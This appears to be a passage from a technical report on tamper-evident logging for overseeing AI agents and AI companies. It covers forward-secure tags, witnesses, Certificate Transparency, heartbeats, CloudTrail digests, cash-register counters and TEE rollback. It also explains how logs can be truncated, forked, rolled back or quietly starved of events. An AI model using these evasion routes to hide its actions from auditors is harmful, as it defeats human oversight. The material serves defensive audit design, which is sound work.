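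Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, so Ma and Tsudik keep two running tags that start from different keys. Auditors can check one, and only the trusted server can check the other. A dishonest auditor could alter the log and fool other auditors, but not the server. The two tags replace the hash and MAC, together at least 512 bits, that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme stores with each entry.

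If a log keeps only the running tag and a disk error damages one entry out of a million, verification fails without showing which entry is damaged. Keeping the individual tags as well would locate the damage, but it would also make truncation possible again, because the method of combining tags is public and an intruder could combine the first 95 into a valid μ_95. Ma and Tsudik mention extensions that prevent this recombination.

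### Broken and repaired schemes

Ma and Tsudik also proposed a version with digital signatures, so that anyone could verify a log without a secret key. They built it with three signature schemes. BM-FssAgg was the fastest at 5.55 milliseconds per entry, followed by AR-FssAgg at 11.66 and the third scheme at 30.

The two faster schemes, BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg, turned out to be insecure. *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* (Hartung, 2017) presents two attacks on them and two on a rival scheme, LogFAS. All three schemes had come with security proofs, and Hartung found the errors in those proofs. According to *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017), the attacks allow someone to recover secret keys and forge logs, and the schemes are no longer advisable. Hartung did not attack the MAC version in the table.

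*Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures* (Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues, 2017) addresses the fragility of a single tag by keeping several combined signatures, each over a different selection of entries. Its small example has six entries and four combined signatures, which cover entries 1, 4 and 6; entries 1, 2 and 5; entries 2, 3 and 4; and entries 3, 5 and 6. If someone damages entry 3, the last two signatures fail, but the first two still verify and together authenticate every other entry. Damage to both entry 1 and entry 3 would make all four fail, but larger arrangements tolerate more errors.

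The scheme detects truncation by keeping a separate signature on the log's current length and erasing the old one whenever an entry arrives. A log cut from 100 entries to 95 needs a signature on the number 95, which the machine destroyed when it wrote entry 96. But the signing key changes only once per period, so an intruder who breaks in during the period in which the machine wrote those entries can use the key to sign the number 95. The scheme is also slow, taking 60 to 68 milliseconds to add an entry on a laptop, or about 15 entries a second.

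Hartung and colleagues' security definition does not count a log state as a forgery if the attacker had already obtained its signature. The proof therefore does not rule out the attack in the last two rows of the table.

Flaws in the surrounding software can undermine sound cryptography. *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, by Dörre and Ottenhues, examines the optional forward-secure seal in journald, the standard logging program on many Linux systems. The seal's key changes at fixed intervals, for example every 15 minutes. An intruder gets the key for the current interval and can easily truncate that part of the log, which the design accepts. The paper also reports three unintended vulnerabilities. One let an attacker invent entries for any past time without the checking tool reporting a problem, another let truncation go unnoticed, and the third affected the filters through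 which an administrator views the log. Dörre and Ottenhues proposed patches for the serious ones. In their corrected model, the checker rejects a log unless every interval up to the one in question has its final seal, so it detects missing intervals.

### Nitro's encrypted tags

The saved-copy attack works because old tags remain readable. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) built Nitro, a Linux logger that keeps the current running tag in memory and only occasionally writes an encrypted copy to disk. They show why encryption is necessary using KennyLoggings, an earlier logger that stores its tags unencrypted. An intruder can pick any earlier point in a KennyLoggings log, delete everything after it and present the matching tag, and the attack succeeds every time.

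Nitro computes a running tag T_i by combining the MACs of successive entries with XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit. It also holds a short secret state. After each entry, it derives a new state and a new key from the old state and overwrites the old values. To save the tag, it also derives a mask from the old state and stores T_i XOR mask_i. An intruder who arrives after entry 100 may find the masked copy of T_95 on disk, but would need the erased state to unmask it. Working back from T_100 to T_95 would require the keys for entries 96 to 100, which Nitro has also erased.

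The saved copies also help an auditor find where tampering began. Suppose Nitro stored masked tags after entries 25, 50 and 75, and an intruder later changed entry 60. The auditor, who knows the starting secrets, recomputes all three tags. Only the first two match, so the first 50 entries are genuine and still usable as evidence.

The proof assumes that the intruder cannot read the secrets in the operating system's memory before gaining full control of the machine. A saved image of the whole machine from the time of entry 95 would contain the tag, the key and the state together. Restoring that image would roll the log back to entry 95, and protecting against this requires something the image doesn't include, such as a counter in separate hardware.

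Zhao and colleagues also measured how many events loggers drop when the machine is busy. Nitro lost almost none, while the other systems lost between 31% and 98% under the same conditions. If a logger drops an event before tagging it, the event uses no key and contributes nothing to the running tag, so the log still verifies without it. An intruder could exploit this by flooding the machine with harmless activity at the right moment. Nitro's capacity may matter more than its encryption for keeping the log complete.

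### An operator who has the first key

All these schemes assume that the machine was honest when it wrote the entries and that nobody kept the old keys. John Kelsey, co-author of the 1998 scheme, made this point in an email that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*. An operator who kept the first key can compute μ_95 for a log of 95 entries and then write a different entry 96. The same applies to Nitro's masks and to Hartung and colleagues' signature on the log's length. So although erasing keys protects an operator from intruders, a regulator can't rely on it to stop the operator from changing the log.

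*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes open-source software that checks an AI agent's plans for editing a human genome before anyone carries them out. The software decides whether to allow each plan, refuse it or send it for review, and it keeps a hash-chained audit log. In the released version, the same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that this administrator could cut the log short, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain. An optional secret key protects against someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key, but it doesn't protect against the administrator.

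BioFirewall's verifier therefore accepts a log head and the number of entries it covers, both saved elsewhere. If an outsider holds the head for 100 entries, a log with 95 fails verification, and the count shows that at least five are missing. If the log has 103 entries, its head at the hundredth entry must match the outsider's, so the operator cannot rewrite the first 100 entries undetected. The operator can still remove entries added after the latest head was saved, such as the last ten of 100 if that head covers only 90. The developers suggest regularly depositing these values in an append-only store run by a second party, but they do not run one themselves.

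In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines keeping separate logs periodically send each other their current hashes. To hide a change to one log, an intruder would then also have to alter that log's earlier hashes on other machines, which may not be compromised.

### Two versions of one log

An outsider's copy of the head helps only if other readers see the same log. Suppose the operator of the five-payment log from the first section keeps two versions, to show the $45 payment to the bank but hide it from an auditor. At four payments, the bank's version has the signed head 15. The auditor's version omits the $45 payment, so the $21 payment comes fourth and the signed head is 88. Both versions grow only at the end, so the operator can give both readers valid consistency proofs for years.

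The two readers can expose the deception by comparing the signed heads they received. If the heads are for the same log at the same length but have different hashes, they prove that the operator forked it. If one reader has a head for four payments and the other has one for a longer log, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two, which the operator cannot supply.

An operator could also show the auditor an out-of-date head. The auditor sees three payments and the head 94 long after the log has grown to five payments. Comparing heads shows only that the auditor is behind. It does not prove misconduct, because 94 is a genuine earlier state and a valid consistency proof connects it to 74. Preventing this requires a date on each head and a limit on how old a head readers will accept.

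Crosby and Wallach require auditors to reconcile the heads they get from different clients. At least one auditor must examine each head, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. If a logger can predict that nobody will check a particular head, it can tamper with the events that head covers. The alternative is to publish heads where everyone sees the same ones.

### Witnesses

Exchanging heads directly is hard when readers are strangers, are offline, or number in the millions. A witness can compare heads for them before they accept one. For each log, the witness stores the length and hash of the last head it signed. When the log grows, its operator sends the witness the new head and a consistency proof that it extends the old one. The witness signs the new head only if the proof is valid, then stores it in place of the old one. Readers reject any head that lacks enough witnesses' signatures.

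The number of signatures a reader should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are *n* witnesses and each reader requires *k* signatures. To get two conflicting heads accepted, an operator needs *k* signatures on each, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. If at most *f* witnesses are dishonest, a split view is impossible when 2*k* − *n* is greater than *f*. With ten witnesses, of which up to three may be dishonest, readers should require seven signatures, because any two groups of seven share at least four members. With a bare majority of six, two dishonest witnesses could support a fork. The rule assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses.

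Witnessing takes little work, because consistency proofs are short and the witness stores only a number and a hash for each log. The witness doesn't have to see the entries, which would matter to an AI company unwilling to reveal its agents' activity or its training runs.

Once enough witnesses have signed a head that covers an entry, the operator can no longer get readers to accept a later head that omits it. Until then the operator can still drop the entry, which gives it up to an hour if witnesses sign hourly. It can also destroy the entry's contents at any time and leave only the hash, because witnesses keep no copies. Crosby and Wallach regard such destruction as impractical to prevent and rely on replication instead. Witnesses can do nothing about an entry that the operator never submits, so if the recorder skips the $45 payment for everyone, all ten witnesses will sign 88.

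### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, the largest deployed system of this kind, reduces that last problem by making unlogged items useless. A certificate authority is a company that vouches for a website's identity by issuing it a certificate. Anyone holding a false certificate for a bank can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency's public logs let the real bank look for certificates in its name, but an authority that had issued a false one would prefer not to log it.

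Browsers pressure certificate authorities to log the certificates they issue. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. The website presents the timestamp with its certificate, and the browser refuses the connection if there is no valid timestamp. Chrome has applied this rule to newly issued certificates since April 2018, Apple's software since October 2018, and desktop Firefox since February 2025. Chrome requires timestamps from at least two logs with different operators.

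A timestamp proves only that the log's operator promised to add the certificate. Many logs set the merge delay at 24 hours, and an attacker could use a false certificate for that long before the bank could find it. A dishonest operator could also sign the promise and never add the certificate, or add it only to a version of the log that the bank does not see. Laurie and colleagues' 2013 specification relies on auditors to exchange heads and discover such conflicts. Browsers could ask the log for an inclusion proof on each visit, but this would reveal to the operator which sites a person was visiting. As a compromise, Chrome checks a small sample of the timestamps its users receive against the certificates Google has found in the logs.

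Newer logs built on a design called Sunlight remove the wait between promise and inclusion by adding the certificate to the tree before they return the timestamp. A dishonest operator can still keep two trees.

Witnesses could prevent this, but by 2025 they were more widely used in small systems than in browsers. Sigsum, a public log for signatures on software and other data, lets each verifier choose which witnesses, and how many of them, must have signed a head before the verifier trusts an entry. Several log projects also share a written protocol for requesting witnesses' signatures, so one witness can serve many logs. Browsers at the time accepted certificates even when no witness had signed the log's head.

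The IETF's 2026 draft on Merkle Tree Certificates would change this for certificates that follow it. The authority would have to log a certificate before issuing it, and the certificate would carry an inclusion proof instead of a promise. It would also carry signatures on the log's state from the authority and other parties, and each browser could decide whose signatures to require.

Because those browsers refuse certificates without timestamps, the logs contain nearly every certificate that works in them. Many apps and command-line tools do not check for timestamps and will accept an unlogged certificate. The method also needs someone outside the operator's control to see each item before it takes effect. A payment agent's bank could do this by refusing any instruction without proof that a witnessed log contains it. Training inside the operator's own data centre involves no such outside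 party, so the method leaves the same gap there as PeerReview.

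## What do sequence numbers and signed heartbeats reveal?

A witness can stop a log from shrinking below the last head it signed, but it cannot tell whether anything has happened since. If an operator sends no new head, its system may be idle or cut off from the network, or the operator may be hiding something. Sequence numbers reduce this uncertainty by exposing entries missing from the middle of a record, and heartbeats reduce it by limiting how long the end can stay hidden.

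A reader who receives entries numbered 1, 2, 3 and 5 knows that exactly one entry is missing and where it belongs. A hash chain would also reveal the gap, because entry 5 would not link to entry 3, but it would not show how many entries were missing. Sequence numbers also help someone who holds only a few scattered entries, such as a customer with a single receipt.

Sequence numbers reveal a missing entry only when a later one arrives, so they do not expose truncation. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for monitoring groups of AI agents, numbers the entries on each channel separately and raises an alarm when the next entry on a channel skips a number. It raises no such alarm if no further entry arrives.

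### Who assigns the number, and when

If the recorder in the five-payment example drops the $45 payment and then numbers what is left, the other four become entries 1 to 4, with no gap. If the agent's bank instead numbers each payment instruction as it arrives, the $21 payment is number 5, so a log without the $45 payment jumps from 3 to 5. Sequence numbers are evidence of completeness only if something the operator doesn't control assigns them before the operator can decide to leave an event out.

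Assigning sequence numbers early helps even when everyone is honest. If a program numbers an entry only when writing it to disk, an entry lost from memory in a crash leaves no gap in the sequence. Numbering the entry when the event begins makes the loss detectable, provided the last number assigned survives the crash.

Each source also needs its own sequence. If fifty machines shared one, they would have to coordinate over every entry, and a reader who received entries from only ten of them would see gaps wherever the other forty had written. Separate sequences avoid both problems, but the verifier then needs a list of the machines, because a machine that never sends anything leaves no gap in the others' numbers.

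### Signed syslog

Servers, routers and many other devices send their log messages to a central collector in a standard format called syslog. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010), an IETF standard, adds signatures and numbering to syslog. The device sends its ordinary messages unchanged and from time to time adds a signature block, which covers up to 99 recent messages.

| Field in the signature block | Meaning | Example |
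|---|---|---|
| Reboot session ID | Which period between restarts this is | 7 |
| Global block counter | How many blocks the device has already sent in this session | 40 |
| First message number | The number of the first message the block covers | 1001 |
| Count | How many messages the block covers | 5 |
| Hash block | One hash for each message | Five hashes |
| Signature | The device's signature on the whole block | |

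The collector hashes every message it receives and compares the results with the hashes in this block. If only the third hash has no match, message 1003 is missing. The collector cannot reconstruct the text, but it can recognise the message if someone produces it later. If a whole block goes missing, the next one to arrive has the block counter 42 instead of 41, and its first message number is higher than 1006. Because networks lose messages, the device may send each block several times.

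A message has no protection until a block covers it. For collectors that need to verify most messages within 60 seconds, and all of them within three minutes, Kelsey and colleagues suggest generating a block at most 30 seconds after its first message and resending it five times. If five minutes is acceptable, they suggest a maximum delay of 300 seconds and two resends.

The count must be at least 1, so a device with nothing to report cannot send an empty block. A collector that receives nothing therefore can't tell whether the device has nothing to report or has stopped working.

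The standard also covers devices that send different messages to different collectors, such as urgent ones to a security team and routine ones to an archive. A device can divide its messages into as many as 192 groups, each numbered separately, so that each collector receives a continuous sequence. If the device instead uses one group and sends every block to both collectors, each receives hashes of messages intended for the other. Kelsey and colleagues acknowledge that a collector then cannot detect gaps, because it cannot tell whether a missing message was meant for it.

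Restarts are harder to handle. After a reboot, the message numbers start again from 1 and the session ID has to increase. The device may add one to the previous ID or use the current time in seconds. Both methods prevent confusion between sessions, but only consecutive IDs reveal that an entire session is missing, as when 7 is followed by 9. A device that cannot guarantee an increase must always use 0, so the collector cannot separate that device's sessions by ID.

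Whichever method the device uses, the new session doesn't show where the old one ended. Session 8 begins at message 1 whether session 7 ended at message 1005 or 1050. An intruder could therefore delete the last messages before the collector receives them and reboot the machine, and the restart would look normal. A recorder could prevent this by opening each session with the previous session's last number and log head, provided that both survive the reboot unaltered. Counters in protected hardware, which the next section covers, are one way to protect that number.

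### What a heartbeat contains

A heartbeat is a signed message that the recorder sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. A simple format has the session ID, the time, the last sequence number and the log head, with a signature over all four. For the payment agent, whose log heads after three, four and five payments were 94, 15 and 74, a few minutes might look like this:

| Heartbeat due | Last number | Log head | What the verifier does |
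|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 3 | 94 | Stores the number and the head |
| 10:01 | 3 | 94 | Notes that the log has not grown |
| 10:02 | 5 | 74 | Asks for proof that the log with head 74 extends the one with head 94 |
| 10:03 | Nothing arrives | | Counts one miss |

The verifier accepts a heartbeat if the signature is valid, the time is current, the sequence number has not fallen and the new head extends the old one. If the sequence number has not changed, the head must not have changed either. A heartbeat that breaks any of these rules raises an alarm immediately. Because networks occasionally lose messages, the verifier allows a few missed heartbeats before it raises an alarm.

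After the 10:02 heartbeat, the operator can no longer remove the fourth or fifth payment unnoticed. It could still remove a payment that the recorder logged ten seconds later, by stopping the heartbeats, but the silence would soon raise the alarm. If heartbeats are due every Δ minutes, the verifier allows g minutes for slow delivery, and *k* consecutive misses trigger the alarm, then

longest detection delay = *k*Δ + g

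With one heartbeat a minute, three misses and five seconds' grace, the delay is at most 3 minutes and 5 seconds. A recorder that writes 200 entries a minute could lose about 617 entries from the end of its log in that time. More frequent heartbeats would reduce that number but require more signatures and traffic.

The timestamp in a heartbeat does not prove that the recorder was running at that time. An operator could sign an hour of idle heartbeats in advance, switch the recorder off and have a script send them on schedule. To prevent this, the verifier can issue a fresh random number before each heartbeat and require that heartbeat to include it. This needs a two-way connection, which some secure facilities would not allow.

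### How many false alarms to expect

If 10,000 devices each send one heartbeat a minute, they send 14.4 million a day. If the network loses 0.1% of these at random, the chance that three particular heartbeats in a row go missing is 0.001³, or one in a billion. With 14.4 million possible starting points a day, an alarm triggered by three misses in a row would go off falsely about 0.014 times a day, or once every 69 days.

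| Consecutive misses before an alarm | False alarms per day | Longest detection delay, without grace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,400 | 1 minute |
| 2 | 14.4 | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 0.000014 | 4 minutes |

On these assumptions, waiting one more minute makes false alarms a thousand times rarer, so three misses looks like an excellent choice.

But the calculation assumes that losses are independent, and real losses tend to cluster. A failed switch or a software update cuts a device off for several minutes. Suppose the network still loses 0.1% of heartbeats overall, but always in ten-minute outages, each long enough to trigger an alarm. Each device then misses an average of 1.44 heartbeats a day, which is 0.144 outages. Across 10,000 devices, that makes 1,440 false alarms a day, or 100,000 times the earlier estimate.

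If the devices also share a network connection, they all go silent together, and the operator would have about one outage a week with 10,000 alarms each time. Staff would reasonably treat each outage's alarms as one incident. An intruder who wanted to disable a single recorder could therefore wait for the next outage, or cause one, so that the recorder's alarm would be hidden among the other 9,999.

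Requiring eleven misses would suppress every alarm from a ten-minute outage, but it would also give an intruder eleven minutes before an alarm. Sending heartbeats over two networks that rarely fail together would reduce false alarms without adding delay, though it costs more. The operator should measure how long its outages last and how many devices they affect before setting the threshold, because the average loss rate is a poor guide to either. A threshold only finds gaps, and a later section covers how to judge whether a gap has an innocent cause.

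### Sending the evidence with the heartbeat

A basic heartbeat shows that entries exist without delivering them, so an intruder can still destroy entries that have not left the machine. *PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that sends the entries themselves on a fixed schedule. It relays security alerts from a company's machines to a central server, and is designed for attackers who may control both the network and the machine that raises the alert.

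PillarBox seals each message with a key that it then replaces, as in the forward-secure schemes of the previous section, and adds the message to a fixed-size buffer. At every interval it encrypts and sends the whole buffer, even if nothing new has happened. New messages overwrite the oldest ones, so PillarBox normally sends each message several times.

Suppose the buffer holds 100 messages, the machine writes 20 a minute and PillarBox sends the buffer once a minute. The server has everything up to message 1000. If the next four transmissions fail, the fifth contains messages 1001 to 1100 and nothing is missing. If five fail, the sixth begins at message 1021, and the server can detect that messages 1001 to 1020 are permanently lost.

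This check also limits an attack in which an intruder who has just triggered an alert could generate thousands of harmless messages to push it out of the buffer before the next transmission. The alert would be lost, but the server would detect the jump in sequence numbers. Deleting the buffer leaves a similar gap, because the intruder no longer has the keys needed to seal replacements for the missing messages. Blocking the network stops the transmissions, which the server should detect because one is due at every interval.

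Bowers and colleagues point out that an attacker can learn how a company's alerts work just by watching network traffic. Sending the same amount of encrypted data every time also keeps the attacker from telling whether their last action triggered an alert, so they don't know whether there is anything to suppress.

PillarBox can protect an alert only if the alert enters the buffer before the intruder gains control. In experiments, Bowers and colleagues found that it could secure alerts about a takeover even when the attack aimed to silence them. After the takeover, the intruder can keep sending reassuring messages on time, as with the earlier schemes.

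### CloudTrail's hourly digests

CloudTrail records activity in a customer's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, and delivers the log files to the customer's storage. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, if the customer turns on validation, the service also delivers a signed digest file every hour, even when there is no activity to log. Each digest lists that hour's log files with their hashes, and includes the hash and signature of the previous digest.

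CloudTrail delivers a digest even when there has been no activity, with an empty list of log files. Huawei Cloud's logging service does the same. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, customers can use an empty digest to assert positively that no log files were delivered in a given period. This doesn't show that nothing happened in that period, because each digest covers the files CloudTrail delivered during the hour, and an event late in one hour can first appear in the next hour's digest.

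AWS's validation tool starts with the newest digest in the requested period and works backwards. If someone has deleted a digest from the middle, the tool reports the time range it cannot validate. If someone has deleted the newest digest, no later digest refers to it, but a customer who knows that a digest is due every hour can notice it is missing.

In one of AWS's sample outputs, the tool reports 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files as valid. The 63 apparently exclude files listed only in the invalid digest, because the tool can't check them, so the total doesn't show that every log file survived.

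Ordinary events also interrupt the sequence. If a customer turns validation off at noon on 2 January and on again at noon on 10 January, CloudTrail creates no digests for the log files it delivered in between. The first digest after the break has empty fields in place of the reference to its predecessor. An intruder with administrator rights could create the same gap. It would be visible, but nobody could use digests to check whether the log files from those days were complete. If the customer stops logging, CloudTrail delivers a final digest covering events up to and including the command to stop.

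A mistake in the storage settings can also block delivery. AWS tries to redeliver the missing digests once the customer has fixed the problem, but they may arrive out of order, so the chain can look broken for a while. AWS also issues "backfill" digests, which form a separate chain, for log files that it processed too late for the original digest. Many breaks are therefore not attacks, but a verifier who dismissed them all as delivery problems would be easy to fool.

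AWS writes and signs the digests, so they provide evidence against a customer who edits its own logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that this trust in AWS fails if AWS is a party to the dispute. An AI company that ran its own cloud and signed its own digests would be in that position.

### Missing epochs and missing events

*Agent Flight Recorder* groups an AI agent's events into epochs, typically of 100 events, and builds a Merkle tree over each. It then links the tree's root M_t to the previous epoch's result:

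R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

The recorder publishes each R_t on a blockchain. If someone later deletes epoch 6, epoch 7 refers to a value that matches nothing in the remaining record, so the verifier can detect that an epoch is missing.

A simple hash chain revealed nine of ten test deletions, each at a different position in a log of 10,000 events. It missed only the deletion of the final event, which has no successor. Adding epochs revealed that deletion too, because the recorder had already committed to the final event when it closed the epoch.

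All these events had entered the log before someone deleted them. But if an event never reaches the recorder, the next one gets its number, and the epoch still closes after 100 events with a valid root. The paper states that suppression within an epoch is undetectable from the log alone. Smaller epochs do not help, since an event can be left out of an epoch of ten just as easily.

Smaller epochs do shorten the time in which an intruder can alter events before publication. For an agent that records one event a second, *Agent Flight Recorder* gives these estimates for a low-cost blockchain:

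| Events per epoch | Time before publication | Cost per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

The times assume a steady stream of events, but agents work in bursts. Epochs close after a set number of events rather than a set time, so an agent that stops at event 50 leaves half an epoch unpublished for as long as it stays idle. An operator can also delay publication deliberately. The paper suggests that someone watch for irregular publication, but irregularity is hard to define when the timing depends on the agent's workload. Closing an epoch every minute, even if it is empty, would turn publication into a heartbeat, and the watcher could then check for missed deadlines.

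### A live sender with a disabled sensor

A heartbeat proves that the program holding the signing key is running, but not that it still receives the events it should record. If someone removes the logging call from the payment agent's code, the heartbeat program will keep signing "last number 5, head 74" every minute. Its signatures, times and heads will all be correct, and the agent will appear to be idle.

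This can easily happen by accident. A software update may rename the function the recorder monitors, or an engineer may filter out a noisy category of event and forget to restore it. Disabling the sensor is also much safer for an operator with something to hide than stopping the heartbeats, because missing heartbeats would raise an alarm within minutes.

A verifier can test for missing events by causing known events and checking that they appear in the log. For example, the verifier could use a normal customer account to ask the payment agent to pay $1 to an account the verifier controls. If the payment arrives but no entry follows, the recorder is not capturing payments. The test has to start where real events start, because a test message inserted directly into the recorder would show only that the recorder can write, which the heartbeats already suggest.

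One test is enough to expose a sensor that misses everything. If the recorder misses a random fraction *f* of events, the chance that *n* tests reveal the problem is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of detection takes 29 tests if the recorder misses 10% of events, and 299 if it misses 1%. With one test an hour, a completely disabled sensor can go unnoticed for up to an hour, plus the time allowed for the entry to appear, even if heartbeats arrive every minute.

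The formula applies only if the recorder treats test events like any others. An operator that can recognise the tests will record all of them and omit other events as it chooses. An operator that wants to hide only payments above $10,000 will pass any number of $1 tests, even without recognising them. The tests should therefore resemble the events an operator would most want to hide, which is easy for payments and expensive for large training runs. The tests are also real events with real effects, so the verifier has to keep a private list of them and later remove them from any totals.

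### Receipts from German cash registers

Shops that want to evade tax have a reason to remove sales from their records. German law requires electronic cash registers to record each transaction "separately, completely, correctly and in a timely and orderly manner", in the English wording given in VATupdate's *Uniform digital interface for POS systems DSFinV-K* (2021). To support this duty, the rules require a security module, rather than the shop's own software, to number the transactions.

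Standards from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) require this module to increase the transaction number each time a transaction starts and never to reuse a number, even across different registers. Since the module assigns the number at the start, a sale that a cashier abandons halfway has already used one, and the shop cannot wait to see how a sale turns out before deciding whether to number it.

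The module also keeps a signature counter. The German federal government's draft amendment to the cash-register ordinance, *Verordnung Regierungsentwurf KassenSichV*, added this counter and a check value to the details that every receipt must show, so that others could verify the receipt.

Suppose a café gives a tax inspector its records for a day, with transactions numbered from 1 to 400. If the café deletes number 212, the inspector sees a gap. If it renumbers the later sales to close the gap, their signatures no longer match. If it instead deletes the last 20 sales, the remaining numbers still look complete, but any customer who kept a receipt from that evening can prove there was a later transaction. The next morning's sales would also reveal the gap, because the signing module continues from the last number it reached.

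The numbering restarts at 0 when the module changes its key. An inspector must therefore know which modules and keys a shop has used, or the shop could hand over one complete sequence and withhold another. Some machines are outside the system. The original draft of the ordinance by Germany's finance ministry, the Bundesministerium der Finanzen, exempted ticket machines, vending machines and cash machines, among others. The later amendment added parking machines and charging points for electric vehicles.

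A cashier who takes cash without entering the sale uses no sequence number, so the sequence has no gap. The customer might notice the missing receipt, but many people don't want one. An inspector can check for this by buying lunch anonymously and later looking for the sale in the records. The purchase serves as a seeded test event.

The counters make it difficult to delete a sale once the module has numbered it, but an unbroken sequence doesn't show how many sales went unrecorded. To estimate that, an inspector needs evidence from outside the register, such as a supplier's invoices. If a café bought enough coffee for 10,000 cups but recorded only 6,000, it would have to explain the difference even if its transaction numbers had no gaps.

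## What does a hardware counter that can only go up guarantee?

A monotonic counter can go up but never down. Keeping one in protected hardware gives any recorder a defence against rollback. For example, the security module in a German cash register continues from the last number it reached, even if the shop restores its files from an old copy.

### Restoring yesterday's backup

Suppose the payment agent's recorder runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the processor isolates a program from the operating system and from administrators. The program loses the contents of its memory whenever it stops, so it seals the log and saves it to an ordinary disk. Sealing means encrypting and authenticating the log with a key that only this program on this processor can obtain.

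On Monday evening the sealed log holds three payments and its head is 94. On Tuesday the recorder adds payments of $45 and $21, which changes the head to 74. On Wednesday an administrator stops the recorder, restores the disk from Monday's backup and restarts the recorder, without needing to read or change any entry. The file decrypts, every hash and signature verifies, and the recorder continues from the third payment.

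*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) gives the example of a cloud operator who looks at sensitive data and then rolls back the audit system to hide the access. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes a software company that wanted to limit how many machine-learning models a customer could train with its program. The customer could get around the limit by restoring the program to an earlier state. Newer TEEs protect entire virtual machines but still allow an attacker to revert the disk after a crash (Crooks, Howard and colleagues, 2025).

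A monotonic counter lets the recorder detect the restored backup. Each time the recorder saves the log, it raises the counter and seals the new value together with the log head. When it restarts, it compares the sealed value with the hardware counter's current value.

| When | Sealed log head | Sealed counter value | Hardware counter | Result at restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday evening | 94 | 3 | 3 | Continues |
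| Tuesday evening | 74 | 5 | 5 | Continues |
| Wednesday, after the restore | 94 | 3 | 5 | Stops: the log is out of date |

The administrator cannot change the sealed 3 to a 5 without the key, and cannot lower the hardware counter to 3.

### A log inside the trusted device

This check warns the recorder, but an outside verifier also needs evidence. In *Attested Append-Only Memory*, Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007) proposed a small trusted component that holds the log itself. It numbers each entry and keeps a running hash of all entries so far. A program can add an entry, look one up, ask for the last one, discard the oldest ones or skip some numbers, but it has no command for replacing an entry. The component signs its answers. Such a signed statement by hardware about its own state is called an attestation.

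To check that nobody has cut off the end of the log, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and asks for the last entry. The component signs the nonce together with the last entry and the running hash. If the operator handed over a copy without the last two payments, its hash would not match the signed one. The operator cannot reuse an older answer because it would contain a different nonce.

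Discarding old entries saves space but leaves a trace. If someone later requests a discarded entry, the component attests that it discarded the entry with that number. This response differs from the one for a number it has not yet assigned.

Chun and colleagues considered five places to put the component. All five can resist malicious software that takes over the main application. If the operator is the adversary, only two work: a service run by a trusted outside party, and tamper-resistant hardware. The other three rely on software to isolate the component, and the operator controls the machine running that software.

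### A counter and a key

Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, showed that the trusted device does not need to store the log. Their device, a "trinket", holds little more than counters and a signing key, and the log stays on an ordinary disk. To record an entry, a program sends the trinket a hash of the entry and the counter value it wants. If this value is not below the current one, the trinket signs an attestation and moves the counter:

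⟨old value, new value, hash of the data⟩

The signature also covers the identities of the trinket and the counter.

In an example from the conference talk slides by Douceur, Lorch and colleagues (2009), the counter stands at 34 and a program submits some data to be bound to the value 36. The trinket returns the attestation ⟨34, 36, data⟩ and the counter moves to 36. The attestation shows that this data is bound to 36 and that nothing is bound to 35.

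Neither fact can change later. If the program requests 35, the trinket rejects the request because the value is too low. If it requests 36 again with different data, the trinket returns ⟨36, 36, other data⟩, and the equal values mark this as a status report, not a new entry. In general, an attestation covers every number above its old value, up to and including its new one. Since each new attestation starts where the last one ended, no two can cover the same number.

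Status reports let a verifier check for newer entries. The verifier sends a nonce, and the trinket returns a signed ⟨36, 36, nonce⟩. The trinket must have signed this after the verifier chose the nonce, so no entry beyond 36 existed when the verifier sent the nonce. If the verifier also holds attestations covering every number from 1 to 36, it has everything anyone had submitted to that counter by then. The report may be out of date a second later, and an operator can refuse to answer, so a verifier would combine such queries with heartbeat deadlines.

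The counter also prevents split views, even if readers never contact each other. If the bank and the auditor both rely on the same counter, the operator cannot show them different entries for number 4. Levin and colleagues used this to simplify PeerReview, the system in which computers log their messages to each other. Its witnesses no longer have to pass signatures among themselves, so the extra traffic grows in proportion to the number of witnesses instead of its square.

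A device could not do this job with much less memory than a counter needs. If it has to attest to *n* messages with fewer than log₂ *n* bits of memory, it has fewer than *n* possible states, so it must be in the same state twice. The second time, it has no trace of what it signed the first time, and the operator can get it to sign something contradictory. For a million messages, the minimum is 20 bits.

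### What the program binds to the counter

The trinket receives only a hash, so it cannot check that a new log head extends the previous one. Suppose the operator binds head 15, which includes the $45 payment, to value 4. It then deletes that payment from the log, adds the $21 payment and binds the new head, 88, to value 5. Both attestations are valid. A verifier who checks only the latest attestation and a fresh status report might accept the altered log. To detect the deletion, the verifier must also ask for the attestation for value 4 and for a proof, which the operator cannot supply, that head 88 extends head 15.

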